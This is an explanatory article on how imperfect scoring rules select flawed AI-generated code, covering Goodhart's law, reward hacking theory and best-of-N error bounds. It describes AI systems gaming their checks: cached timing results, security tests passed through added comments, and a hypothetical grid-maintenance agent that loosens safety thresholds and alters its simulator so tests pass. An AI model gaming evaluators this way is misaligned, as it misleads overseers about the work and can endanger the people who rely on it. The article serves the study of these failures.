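# Errors in the scoring criteria used to select AI-generated code and other outputs

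## How a scoring rule stands in for what people want

Language models can write many programs, proofs or texts for the same task, and developers often use an automatic procedure to choose which one to keep. Each output is called a candidate. The procedure that scores candidates, or just passes or fails them, is called the evaluation function, or evaluator. It may be a test suite, a timing harness, a proof checker, or a second model that grades the first one's work. People rely on it because nobody has time to inspect every candidate. The evaluator approximates the intended standard, which is what people would accept after a full inspection.

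A specification error is a systematic gap between what the evaluator rewards and the intended standard. It can cause a false positive, where the evaluator accepts a candidate that people would reject on inspection, or a false negative, where it rejects one they would accept. The error matters more when the score determines which candidate is selected, and its effect can grow with the number of candidates.

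### Generating, scoring and selecting

A model generates candidates, the evaluator scores them, and a selection rule keeps some and discards the rest. In resampling, the model produces candidates one after another until one passes, so a pass/fail verdict is enough. In best-of-N, the model generates a fixed number N of candidates, and the rule keeps the one with the highest score. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes a matching distinction between verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, and ranking, which compares candidates with one another. Resampling can end with nothing, while best-of-N always returns a candidate, even when all of them are bad.

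Evolutionary search repeats the loop, using the winners to produce the next round's candidates. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, works this way. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The system draws programs from a database and prompts from a pool, and language models propose changes to the code. It compiles, scores and ranks the new versions, then returns only the top-ranking correct ones to the database, with additional mechanisms to keep the population varied. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator the "fitness function", an apt term because the score largely determines which programs are used to produce new ones.

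In all three forms, the model that writes the code can stay unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead uses the score to adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish search from this kind of training because a search can start from an existing program or receive repeated feedback, whereas the models they train must write a fast program in one attempt.

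Developers nevertheless often use the same evaluator for both purposes, because a score produced without human help can be used either to pick a program or to update a model, and building a second evaluator costs money. Selection can also supply training data. Developers of reasoning models collect training examples by resampling against a verifier, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, so a false positive in selection becomes a mislabelled training example. A bad selection affects one choice, and a later check may still catch it. Training on the same error may teach the model to exploit the evaluator's weakness, and that tendency could carry over to other tasks.

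### From a concept to a number

An evaluator turns an idea such as "a good patch" into a number. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes its vocabulary for that step from the social sciences. A construct is something people want to know about but cannot observe, such as a person's socioeconomic status. Its operationalization consists of the observable quantities, such as income, and the assumptions that stand in for it.

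A clear example comes from American healthcare, where some programs offer extra help to the patients who would benefit most, on the assumption that they have the greatest care needs. Many of the models that select these patients use care costs as a proxy for need. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients identified for the program were Black. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly could select too few Black patients.

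Jacobs and Wallach assess a measure by its reliability, meaning whether similar inputs give similar outputs, and its validity, meaning whether it captures the construct it is meant to measure. They treat validity as a matter of degree. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies validity to language model benchmarks in a review of 445 articles, and warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading when validity is low.

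### Two patches and the choices behind a score

Suppose an evaluator scores software patches as 0.7 × the share of tests passed + 0.3 × speed, with speed measured from 0 to 1. Patch A passes every test, has a speed of 0.50 and is safe. Patch B passes 95% of the tests, has a speed of 0.90 and contains a security flaw.

- A: 0.7 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.85
- B: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.935

Patch B wins when the weight on correctness is below 8/9, about 0.889, and patch A wins when it is higher. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for speed, A wins by 0.95 to 0.945. A developer can't choose the weights by measuring the patches, because the right choice depends on how much harm a failed test or a slow program does to the people who run the software.

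The security flaw affects neither result, because neither rule has a term for it. A won the second comparison because it passed more tests, not because it was safer. A patch C that had B's speed and security flaw but passed every test would score 0.97 under the first weights and 0.99 under the second, and no choice of weights would put A ahead of it.

Scores like this are in use. *ISA-Bench* (2026), a set of low-level programming puzzles, uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in most of its games, but adds the efficiency term only if all tests pass. Under that rule, B drops to 0.665 and loses to A. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is stricter. It gives zero to a program that fails any test and scores one that passes them all by its speed-up over the original. Both gates stop B but let C through. Adding a security test that C fails may not be enough to stop it if the score is ungated.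 If the suite had 20 tests, C would now pass 20 of 21 and still beat A by 0.937 to 0.85.

Weights are the most visible of these choices, but someone also decides which quantities to measure, on which inputs, and what result counts as good enough. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematical study that used AlphaEvolve, notes that the meaning of the functions it discovered depends on the test set, the features available to them, the penalties and tie-breakers, and the stopping rule.

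Thresholds can matter a good deal. Chambon and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three different rewards, each a plausible reading of "write correct, fast code". When they rewarded correctness alone, using their improved tests, the model solved 46.9% of problems at the first attempt, and 20.6% with a program at least as fast as the median human solution. When they rewarded correct programs in proportion to their speed, the figures were 43.1% and 21.7%. When they rewarded only correct programs that ranked in the fastest 30% of human solutions, the second figure rose to 31.3% and correctness stayed roughly the same. Changes to the training recipe may account for part of the difference.

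Choosing a scoring rule also requires deciding which mistake is worse, accepting an incorrect program or rejecting a correct one. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct accepted program a value of 1 and a false positive a penalty from 0 to 8, with the high end for uses such as security-sensitive software. If the penalty is c, accepting a program that has passed the tests is worthwhile only when its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and about 89% for c = 8. Two teams with the same tests and candidates could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions. Philosophers call this balancing of harms and benefits under uncertainty inductive risk, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that every benchmark metric contains such a judgment, including one about whose losses count.

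### Kinds of specification error

It helps to separate six ways in which an evaluator can go wrong, though one evaluator may contain several of them.

The simplest error is omission, where the score leaves out something people care about. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, with instructions that described only what the code should do. They then ran separate functional and security tests. Depending on the agent, the code passed the functional tests on between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but even the best agent passed both sets of tests on only 25.1%. So for every agent, at least 65% of the programs that passed the functional tests failed the security tests. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports a similar share, over 70%, on its own tasks. Functional tests also leave out things other than security,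 which is one reason maintainers reject some patches that pass every test.

A proxy is poor when the score includes a criterion but measures it with a quantity that tracks it badly. Care costs are one example, and *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes another. An agent was supposed to build a usable hierarchy of clusters, but its target was a coherence measure. It found that making more and smaller clusters trivially raises coherence, and the deeper levels of its hierarchy collapsed into clusters with a single member. The developers added a constraint and another metric, but none of 15 runs met all three usability criteria at once, and the developers concluded that the conflict between the criteria was structural.

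A scoring rule can have the wrong weights even when it includes every relevant quantity and measures each one accurately, as with Patch C after the security test is added. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) gives more weight to tests that three existing models tend to fail. That may be sensible for training, but a test's difficulty for models doesn't show how much it matters to users, since an easy test can guard against a serious failure.

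Even a sound criterion can give misleading scores if the test inputs are unrepresentative. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) notes that rewards based on small tests can favour brute-force programs that fail larger tests. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), researchers submitted model-written solutions that had passed the private tests of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, to the online judge of LeetCode, a programming-practice site. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

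In a faulty implementation, the criterion is sound but the code that applies it has a bug. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) reports that its timing runs were not isolated from one another, so a program could cache its answers and appear much faster on later runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, mentions candidates that wrongly received high scores from the evaluation function because they returned an unexpected data type. Wu and colleagues examined an existing collection of security tests and found that many inspected the program's text rather than its behaviour, so a candidate could sometimes pass by adding particular comments.

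Overly strict checks cause the opposite error, rejecting correct outputs (false negatives). For example, a test might require exact wording for an error message when the task never specified it. Stroebl and colleagues consider false negatives the lesser problem in resampling, because the model can keep generating candidates until a correct one passes. That seems right when the rejections are random. But if a test rejects every solution that uses the better approach, it will keep doing so however many candidates the model generates.

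Random noise is different from all of these. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement of height as the true height plus an error. If the errors centre on zero, the average of many measurements converges on the truth. If the figures come from dating profiles, where people overstate their height, the average stays too high however many profiles one collects. Timing code can involve both kinds of error. Chambon and colleagues cite earlier work in which identical code showed a spurious 1.91-fold speed-up, and careful repetition can remove much of that kind of error. Repeating the unisolated runs, however, would only reproduce the cached program's false speed. A remedy for noise can also introduce a new proxy. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* counts clock ticks on a simulated processor, which gives the same count every time, but the simulated machine may differ from the one users have.

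### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that selecting for a high score can lead to a bad choice when the score is an imperfect measure of what people want.

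An inexact measure is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Suppose the score M equals the goal G plus noise. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G and probably also had lucky noise. Selecting by M therefore still helps, but the chosen candidate's true quality is on average lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better than average, but the tallest need not be the best.

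In the extremal variant, the link between score and goal holds over the ordinary range of scores but fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind is faster than the gauges were designed to measure. Among ordinary programs, a shorter running time may well indicate a better algorithm, but a running time near zero more likely means that the program skipped the work.

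Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure, or something connected with it, without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, but choosing for length produces long answers without improving quality. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. In a story that may be legend, colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people started farming them. The 2022 paper judged its models too weak for adversarial strategies and cautioned that its findings might not hold for stronger models.

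In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term a precise meaning. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a policy π is a rule for choosing actions and J(π) is the total reward it can expect. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ such that

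J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ increases one reward and decreases the other. If J₁ is the 0.7/0.3 score and J₂ is the intended standard of people who want the safe patch, then A and B are such a pair.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows how easily this happens. All three rooms of a house matter equally, but the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. This reward can't be hacked, because it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If the reward covers only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though two clean rooms are worth more than one. Incorrect weights can cause the same problem. Rewarding the three rooms equally is harmless if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the third room is worth 3, the robot would still prefer cleaning the first two, which are worth 2.5 together, to cleaning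 the third alone.

Over the set of all policies, two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically. The argument is simplest when a policy can toss a biased coin at the start to choose between the best and the worst behaviour. For any policy π, there is a coin bias at which this mixture equals π by the first reward, and a bias at which it equals π by the second. If the two biases differ, a mixture with a bias halfway between them is better than π by one reward and worse by the other. In an unhackable pair, the two biases must therefore be equal for every policy, which means that both rewards rank the policies in the same order.

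Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful proxy with a different ranking always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a missing condition, that the policies must not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they visit each state and take each action. A fixed batch of candidates is finite, so a safe imperfect score can exist for it. However, the theorem does not show whether a particular score is safe, and developers usually write the score before the batch exists.

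Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, since one reversed pair is enough even if no search would ever find it. Hackability also does not guarantee that hacking will occur. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test closer to practice, which applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. Work on code generation tends to use the term more loosely, for any gain in score without a matching gain in what the score was meant to measure. The cached program fits that usage even if it is no worse than the code it replaced.

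## Why choosing among more candidates can magnify an error

If one program in a thousand exploits a loophole in the scoring criteria, a single generated program will rarely be one that does, but a batch of a thousand will probably include at least one, and choosing the top scorer can select it. How fast this risk grows with the number of candidates depends on whether the evaluator passes and fails candidates or ranks them, and on whether its errors occur among ordinary scores or the highest ones.

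### Pass/fail evaluators

Consider resampling on one task. Each sample has a probability p of being correct and passing, and a probability q of being wrong and passing. Otherwise the evaluator rejects it and the model tries again. The chance that the k-th sample is the first to pass and is also correct is (1 − p − q)^(k−1) × p. For a wrong answer the final factor is q. Correct and wrong acceptances therefore stand in the ratio p to q at every attempt, and an accepted answer is correct with probability

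p / (p + q),

whatever the limit N on the number of attempts. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.01 that is 98%. A higher limit makes it likelier that the model ends up with some accepted answer, but that answer is no more and no less reliable.

Across a mixture of tasks the limit does matter. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.01, and half are hard, with p = 0.001 and the same q. For 100 tasks, a developer can expect these results:

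| Attempts allowed per task | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 1.0 | 96% |
| 10 | 49.5 | 5.7 | 90% |
| 100 | 52.1 | 31.4 | 62% |
| No limit | 53.6 | 46.4 | 54% |

After 10 attempts, nearly every easy task has an answer, so almost all later samples go to hard tasks, where only one in eleven accepted answers is correct. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds fewer than three correct answers and about 26 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the net benefit rises from 24 to 44 at 10 attempts, then falls to 21 at 100 and eventually to 7.

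When a task's difficulty is unknown, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong if the model needed many attempts to produce it, because a long run of failures suggests that the task is hard for the model. The number of attempts would add no information if a developer already knew how likely each attempt was to produce a correct answer that passes or a wrong answer that passes, but in practice these chances are unknown. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, gives the share of accepted answers that are false positives as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the chance that an answer is correct, ε is the chance that a wrong answer passes, and ρ is the overall pass rate. If an answer first passes at attempt N, the natural estimate of ρ is 1/N. With ε = 0.005 and a model that is nearly always wrong, an answer that first passes at attempt 100 has about an even chance of being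 a false positive. Human experts who checked accepted answers found more false positives where the model had needed more attempts.

Running the evaluator several times on each answer and taking a majority vote corrects only random mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which voting makes selection worse. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and the evaluator always passes 90% of those and always rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% each have a 75% chance of passing a check, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single check passes 47% of the wrong answers, and 56% of accepted answers are correct. A majority vote over many checks passes all the wrong answers in the first group and rejects those in the second, so 60% of the wrong answers get through and only half of the accepted answers are correct.

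### Ranking by a noisy score

In best-of-N selection, the gap between the chosen output's score and its true quality can grow as N increases, even on a single task. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the reference site Arbital, notes that the expected overestimate increases with the number of options.

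To calculate the size of the effect in the simplest case, suppose each candidate's score is its value plus an error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the highest score among 100 candidates averages about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average they also contribute equally to any given score. About 1.8 of the 3.5 is therefore value, and the rest is error.

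The best of 1,000 has a score of about 4.6 and a value of 2.3. The overstatement has grown from 1.8 to 2.3, and the true value has risen by the same amount. Increasing N therefore selects better programs, even though the winner's score becomes a less accurate measure of its value. Arbital credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with observing that choosing the highest measurement remains the best strategy under a normal distribution. Larger errors slow the gain without reversing it. If the error's standard deviation is 3, real value makes up only a tenth of any score, and the best of 100 has a value of about 0.8.

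That result depends on the errors being the same size for every candidate. In an example from the article, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, yet one of the bad actions gets the highest estimate about 90% of the time. A Bayesian can correct for this by distrusting high estimates in proportion to their uncertainty, but only if the uncertainty estimates are sound, and a wide search will also find candidates for which they are not.

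### Loopholes and long tails

The normal example can be extended with a loophole that one candidate in 1,000 exploits. A candidate that exploits it always gets the top score but is worth 0, the same as an average candidate. The chance that at least one of N candidates exploits the loophole is 1 − 0.999^N.

| N | True value with random error only | Chance that the loophole wins | True value with the loophole |
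|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

A developer who tried N = 10 and N = 100 would see an improvement and might well go on to 1,000. If the loophole did damage, the fall would be steeper. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) makes a related point about hard prompts. For a fixed number of good candidates, adding bad ones can only raise the chance that a bad one scores highest, although a large enough N will also bring in more good ones.

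A rise followed by a fall doesn't require anything as clear-cut as a loophole. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the scores of correct and wrong answers as two separate distributions. Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. For normal distributions this means that correct answers have the higher mean, μc > μw. But if wrong answers have the wider spread, σw > σc, the very highest scores will eventually belong to them. The largest of n normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), and setting the two maxima equal gives the scale at which the wrong answers catch up:

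n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

With a gap of 1 between the means and a difference of 0.5 between the spreads, n* is about 7. If the difference between the spreads is 0.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. The formula only approximates the best N, but it shows that the best number of candidates can be very different for two reward models with the same gap between mean scores. It also shows that testing how often each model prefers the correct answer in a pair may not be enough to tell the two models apart.

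*Whether or Where?* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes of searching more candidates when true value has an upper limit and errors are independent of true value: the winner's true value can keep improving, level off or return to the average, depending on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. To reach a high score s, a worthless candidate needs an error of s, while a good one needs only s − 1. With standard normal errors, the odds that a candidate scoring s is good are e^(s − 1/2) to 1, which is 33 to 1 at s = 4 and keeps growing with s. With exponentially distributed errors, the odds are e to 1, a probability of about 73%, at every high score, so further search brings no improvement. If the probability of a large error falls only as the inverse cube of its size, the odds are 2.4 to 1 at s = 4 and 1.03 to 1 at s = 100, so the winner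 of a very large search is no better than a random candidate. In one collection of reward-model tests, the study found that harmful errors among the top scores were concentrated in code generation.

### How far selection moves from the generator

There is a standard measure of how much best-of-N changes the outputs that people receive. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the ratio between an output's probability after selection and its probability before, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the selected outputs. For best-of-N with no tied scores, it is

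log N − (N − 1)/N.

Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given output. For a random output, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, u has density N·u^(N−1), so selection multiplies an output's probability by that factor. The KL divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's outputs is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. Since the winner's average log u is −1/N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. This slow growth is one reason people have regarded best-of-N as a gentle form of optimisation.

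Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) give the same expression as an upper bound in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* and credit it to earlier work by Beirami and colleagues. Ties can make the actual divergence much smaller. If an evaluator passes half of all outputs and the developer picks at random among those that pass, selection can at most double an output's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

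The formula depends only on the ranking, so it gives 5.9 for N = 1,000 whether the highest scores belong to the best programs or to the ones that exploit a loophole. The divergence limits the damage, since the average true value can't change by more than its full range times √(KL/2). But at N = 10 that allows a change of 84% of the range, and at N = 100 the limit exceeds the whole range, so it no longer constrains the change.

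### Bounds on the loss of true value

A more useful analysis must include the evaluator's accuracy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures it by ε², the average squared difference between the score and the true reward over the generator's ordinary outputs. The paper also measures coverage, which is whether the generator produces good answers at all. The coverage coefficient is the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over the answers y that some better policy π* would give, where π_ref is the generator, and a lower coefficient is better. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, and the generator produces that answer once in 50 attempts, the coefficient is 50.

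Writing C for this coefficient and R for the maximum reward, they prove that best-of-N falls short of the better policy by at most about

R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²),

leaving out constant factors and provided that N is large enough relative to C. The first term shrinks as N grows, because the generator has more chances to produce something good. The second grows, and the reason follows from the derivation above. Selection multiplies an output's probability by at most N, and by 1 on average, so the average of the squared factor is at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the winner's average error is then at most √N times ε.

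For the answer that appears once in 50 attempts, a stronger theorem in the same paper replaces the first term with e^(−N/50), roughly the chance that all N samples miss it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, again leaving out the constants, the two terms add up to 0.44 at N = 50, 0.16 at N = 200 and 0.45 at N = 2,000. These are upper limits, so best-of-N might do much better. But Huang and colleagues also prove that for any N there are problems on which the actual loss is about √(N·ε²), up to logarithmic factors. They add that developers may be unable to tell where performance starts to decline, particularly for an individual prompt.

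The loophole shows how misleading a small average error can be. Suppose an evaluator scores 999 candidates in 1,000 exactly right and gives full marks to the remaining one, which is worthless. Its average squared error is only 0.001. The second term of the bound is then √(N/1,000), which reaches 1, the whole range of rewards, at N = 1,000. At that point, the true chance of choosing the loophole is 63%. The bound is looser at N = 10, where it gives 10% and the true chance is 1%.

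Best-of-N also has a limit that no choice of N removes. For every N, there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N loses about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method would lose only about ε. If ε = 0.001, those losses are about 0.01 and 0.001. The gap arises because N controls both how likely the search is to find good answers and how likely it is to reach rare outputs with unreliable scores. The same paper proposes a pessimistic selection rule that controls the two separately.

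Aminian and colleagues analyse a different change to the rule, soft best-of-N, which draws the winner at random from the N candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score). A β of 0 gives a random choice, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. If one candidate that exploits a loophole scores 1.0 and nine legitimate candidates score 0.9, ordinary best-of-N always picks the exploit, while the soft rule with β = 10 picks it 23% of the time. But a genuinely better candidate also loses most of its advantage under the soft rule.

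Their bound on regret, the gap in average true reward between the optimal policy and this rule, depends on N, on the generator's coverage and on a measure of error that changes with β:

(1/β) · log of the average of exp(β × squared error).

At β = 0 this measure is the ordinary average squared error, and as β grows it approaches the largest squared error on any output. For the evaluator that wrongly gives full marks to one output in 1,000, it is 0.001 at β = 0, 0.31 at β = 10 and 1 in the limit. So the more sharply a rule favours the top score, the less a low average error should reassure a developer. Aminian and colleagues identify conditions under which the soft rule has a lower regret bound than ordinary best-of-N. A lower regret bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss in every case, but their experiments also favour smoothing, especially with poor reward models.

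### Heavy-tailed scores

Huang, Aminian and their colleagues assume in their analyses that rewards have a maximum. Without one, rare outputs might receive enormous scores, and researchers have worried that optimisation would then favour only those outputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study scores whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). A θ of 2 gives tails similar to those of a normal distribution, and a θ below 1 gives heavy tails.

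Training a model with a limit on its KL divergence from the original can fail badly here, a problem that earlier work by Kwa and colleagues named catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose training moves a small probability δ onto outputs that score about t. This adds roughly δ·t^θ to the divergence and about δ·t to the average score. A divergence limit of b allows δ = b/t^θ, which raises the average score by b·t^(1−θ). If θ is below 1, this gain grows without bound as t increases, however small b is, even though almost all of the model's outputs stay the same.

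Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any output by at most N, while training can raise it far more at a similar KL divergence. If a generator produces an output once in 10^20 attempts, a trained model could produce it 1% of the time at a divergence of about 0.40 from that generator. Choosing the best of three has a slightly higher divergence, 0.43, but raises the output's probability to at most three in 10^20. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average score under best-of-N rises no faster than about (log N)^(1/θ), and conclude that it avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof uses the Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily than the related KL divergence does.

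The theorem offers some reassurance, but it concerns the score and not the true value. A loophole that gets the top score from an evaluator with a fixed maximum easily satisfies the theorem, yet is still selected 63% of the time at N = 1,000. The theorem also does not cover errors whose probability falls only as a power of their size. Even for the errors it covers, the limit grows faster when tails are heavier. Going from 10 to 1,000 candidates triples log N, which raises the limit by a factor of 1.7 for θ = 2 and by a factor of 9 for the heavier tail at θ = 0.5.

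These results seem to conflict mainly because they rest on different assumptions about errors. In the normal example, errors are independent of a candidate's value and large ones are very rare, so choosing among more candidates always helps. Huang and colleagues fix only the average size of the error and allow the errors to be arranged in the worst possible way. Applied to the normal example, their argument allows the highest-scoring of 100 candidates to have an average error of 10, but the actual figure is 1.8. For code, the pessimistic assumption often seems closer to the truth. A program that skips the work or returns a cached answer receives a high score because of what is wrong with it, so its error isn't independent of its value.

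### Capable agents and fixed objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and finds the best of all possible courses of action according to a fixed objective. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent reached them. They claim that such an objective leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, unless the designer has put an impractical amount of information into the objective.

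One definition of catastrophe compares two robots built without any information about what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. In a more concrete example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and is scored on reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, causing harm that an incompetent agent could hardly have caused.

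In a simple version of the proof, one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the world may turn out in any of a million ways, each putting a different group of outcomes within the agent's reach. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the objective has to rank a safe outcome highest in every one. Picking out a safe outcome takes about log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of information, so doing so for all million groups takes about 10 million bits. Likewise, in the general theorem, the information required is at least D/a, where D grows as safe outcomes become rarer and a is the greatest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

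Whether that is prohibitive depends on how many bits are needed. Ten million bits fit into little more than a megabyte, but a person choosing between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so collecting them this way would take at least 10 million choices. Marklund and colleagues arrive at far larger figures for their coding agent. They define an outcome as a full record of everything the agent will observe, and suppose that specifying one might take terabytes and that the objective would need to cover millions or billions of them.

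The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one gives no information about the others. Human preferences don't meet this assumption, since someone who objects to the deletion of a customer database will object whichever customers are in it. The paper addresses this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known clusters and everything in a cluster has the same value. The result then depends on how easily an agent can reach a cluster. The paper argues that clusters may be no easier to reach than single outcomes, but it assumes that an agent's actions have deterministic results and that all outcomes in a cluster are equally attainable. Its conclusion seems doubtful for many programming tasks. "The program sorts its input and changes nothing else" describes a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could reach one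 of them in almost any environment. In that case a is close to 1 and most of the bound disappears. The argument is stronger for an agent that runs a power grid for years than for a search that selects a sorting function.

Two further conditions matter for the selection of code. First, the designer must fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, whereas developers usually repair a test suite when they discover a loophole. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can rule out any particular failure once someone has identified it, and they leave objectives that people keep updating to future work. Second, the agent must optimise without limit. By contrast, another of their theorems, Goldilocks' Law, shows that under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information about the designer's wishes can produce better results than an ignorant policy if the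 pressure to maximise it is weak enough. Keeping N small is one way to weaken the pressure, but the theorem proves only that a suitable level exists and doesn't provide a way to find it.

### Must an evaluator withstand every input?

The Arbital article comes close to the view that enough search will find any flaw, so only a flawless evaluator is safe. It describes Goodhart's Curse, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. When a powerful system maximises a measure U of some true value V, it tends to end up where U exceeds V, even if U is right on average and the system has no malice. This happens because such errors are most common where U is very high. A more powerful system searches more possibilities and can find smaller flaws.

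Having the system avoid options where it is very uncertain about V may not protect it. Arbital argues that the search will then favour options where the system's uncertainty is too low. The article is more tentative about when the curse applies, noting that nobody has yet set out the exact conditions convincingly.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that a system built to maximise an evaluation will exploit it, but rejects the conclusion that designers need a better evaluator. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, he imagines two children, one who cares about doing what his mother would rate as working hard and one who cares about working hard. The first has a reason to look for ways to mislead his mother into a high rating. The second does not, and if he can think about his own thinking, he has a reason to avoid fooling himself,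 since that would lead him to work less.

On this account, a value is something that influences decisions in particular situations, and it needn't be perfect. One student may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, yet both will probably do well at school. Turner concludes that "the answer is to not need a robust grader." An AI system that cared about producing diamonds might overrate a plan by accident, but it wouldn't search for plans that deceive its own judgment.

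Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this only moves the problem, because any capable system acts on plans that some process has strongly selected, and that process can select for something slightly different from what people wanted. The second child might instead have learned to value difficult work, and sign up for harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. The trainers of a system meant to make diamonds might have rewarded it for pictures they mistook for real diamonds. Considering only two or three plans isn't necessarily safer, because something has already determined which plans those are. Shah also disputes that an imperfect evaluator must fail, since it may be good enough that a particular system can't exploit its remaining errors.

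Turner replies that an imperfect value doesn't come under the same pressure as an imperfect score, because the system uses the value to choose its actions and doesn't search for inputs that maximise it. This is plausible for small differences, such as the one between the two students, but less so for a value that training has attached to the wrong thing, since a capable system would pursue that thing competently. Turner's proposal for the diamond-making system still begins by rewarding a model when it collects diamonds, so somebody has to recognise diamonds correctly during training.

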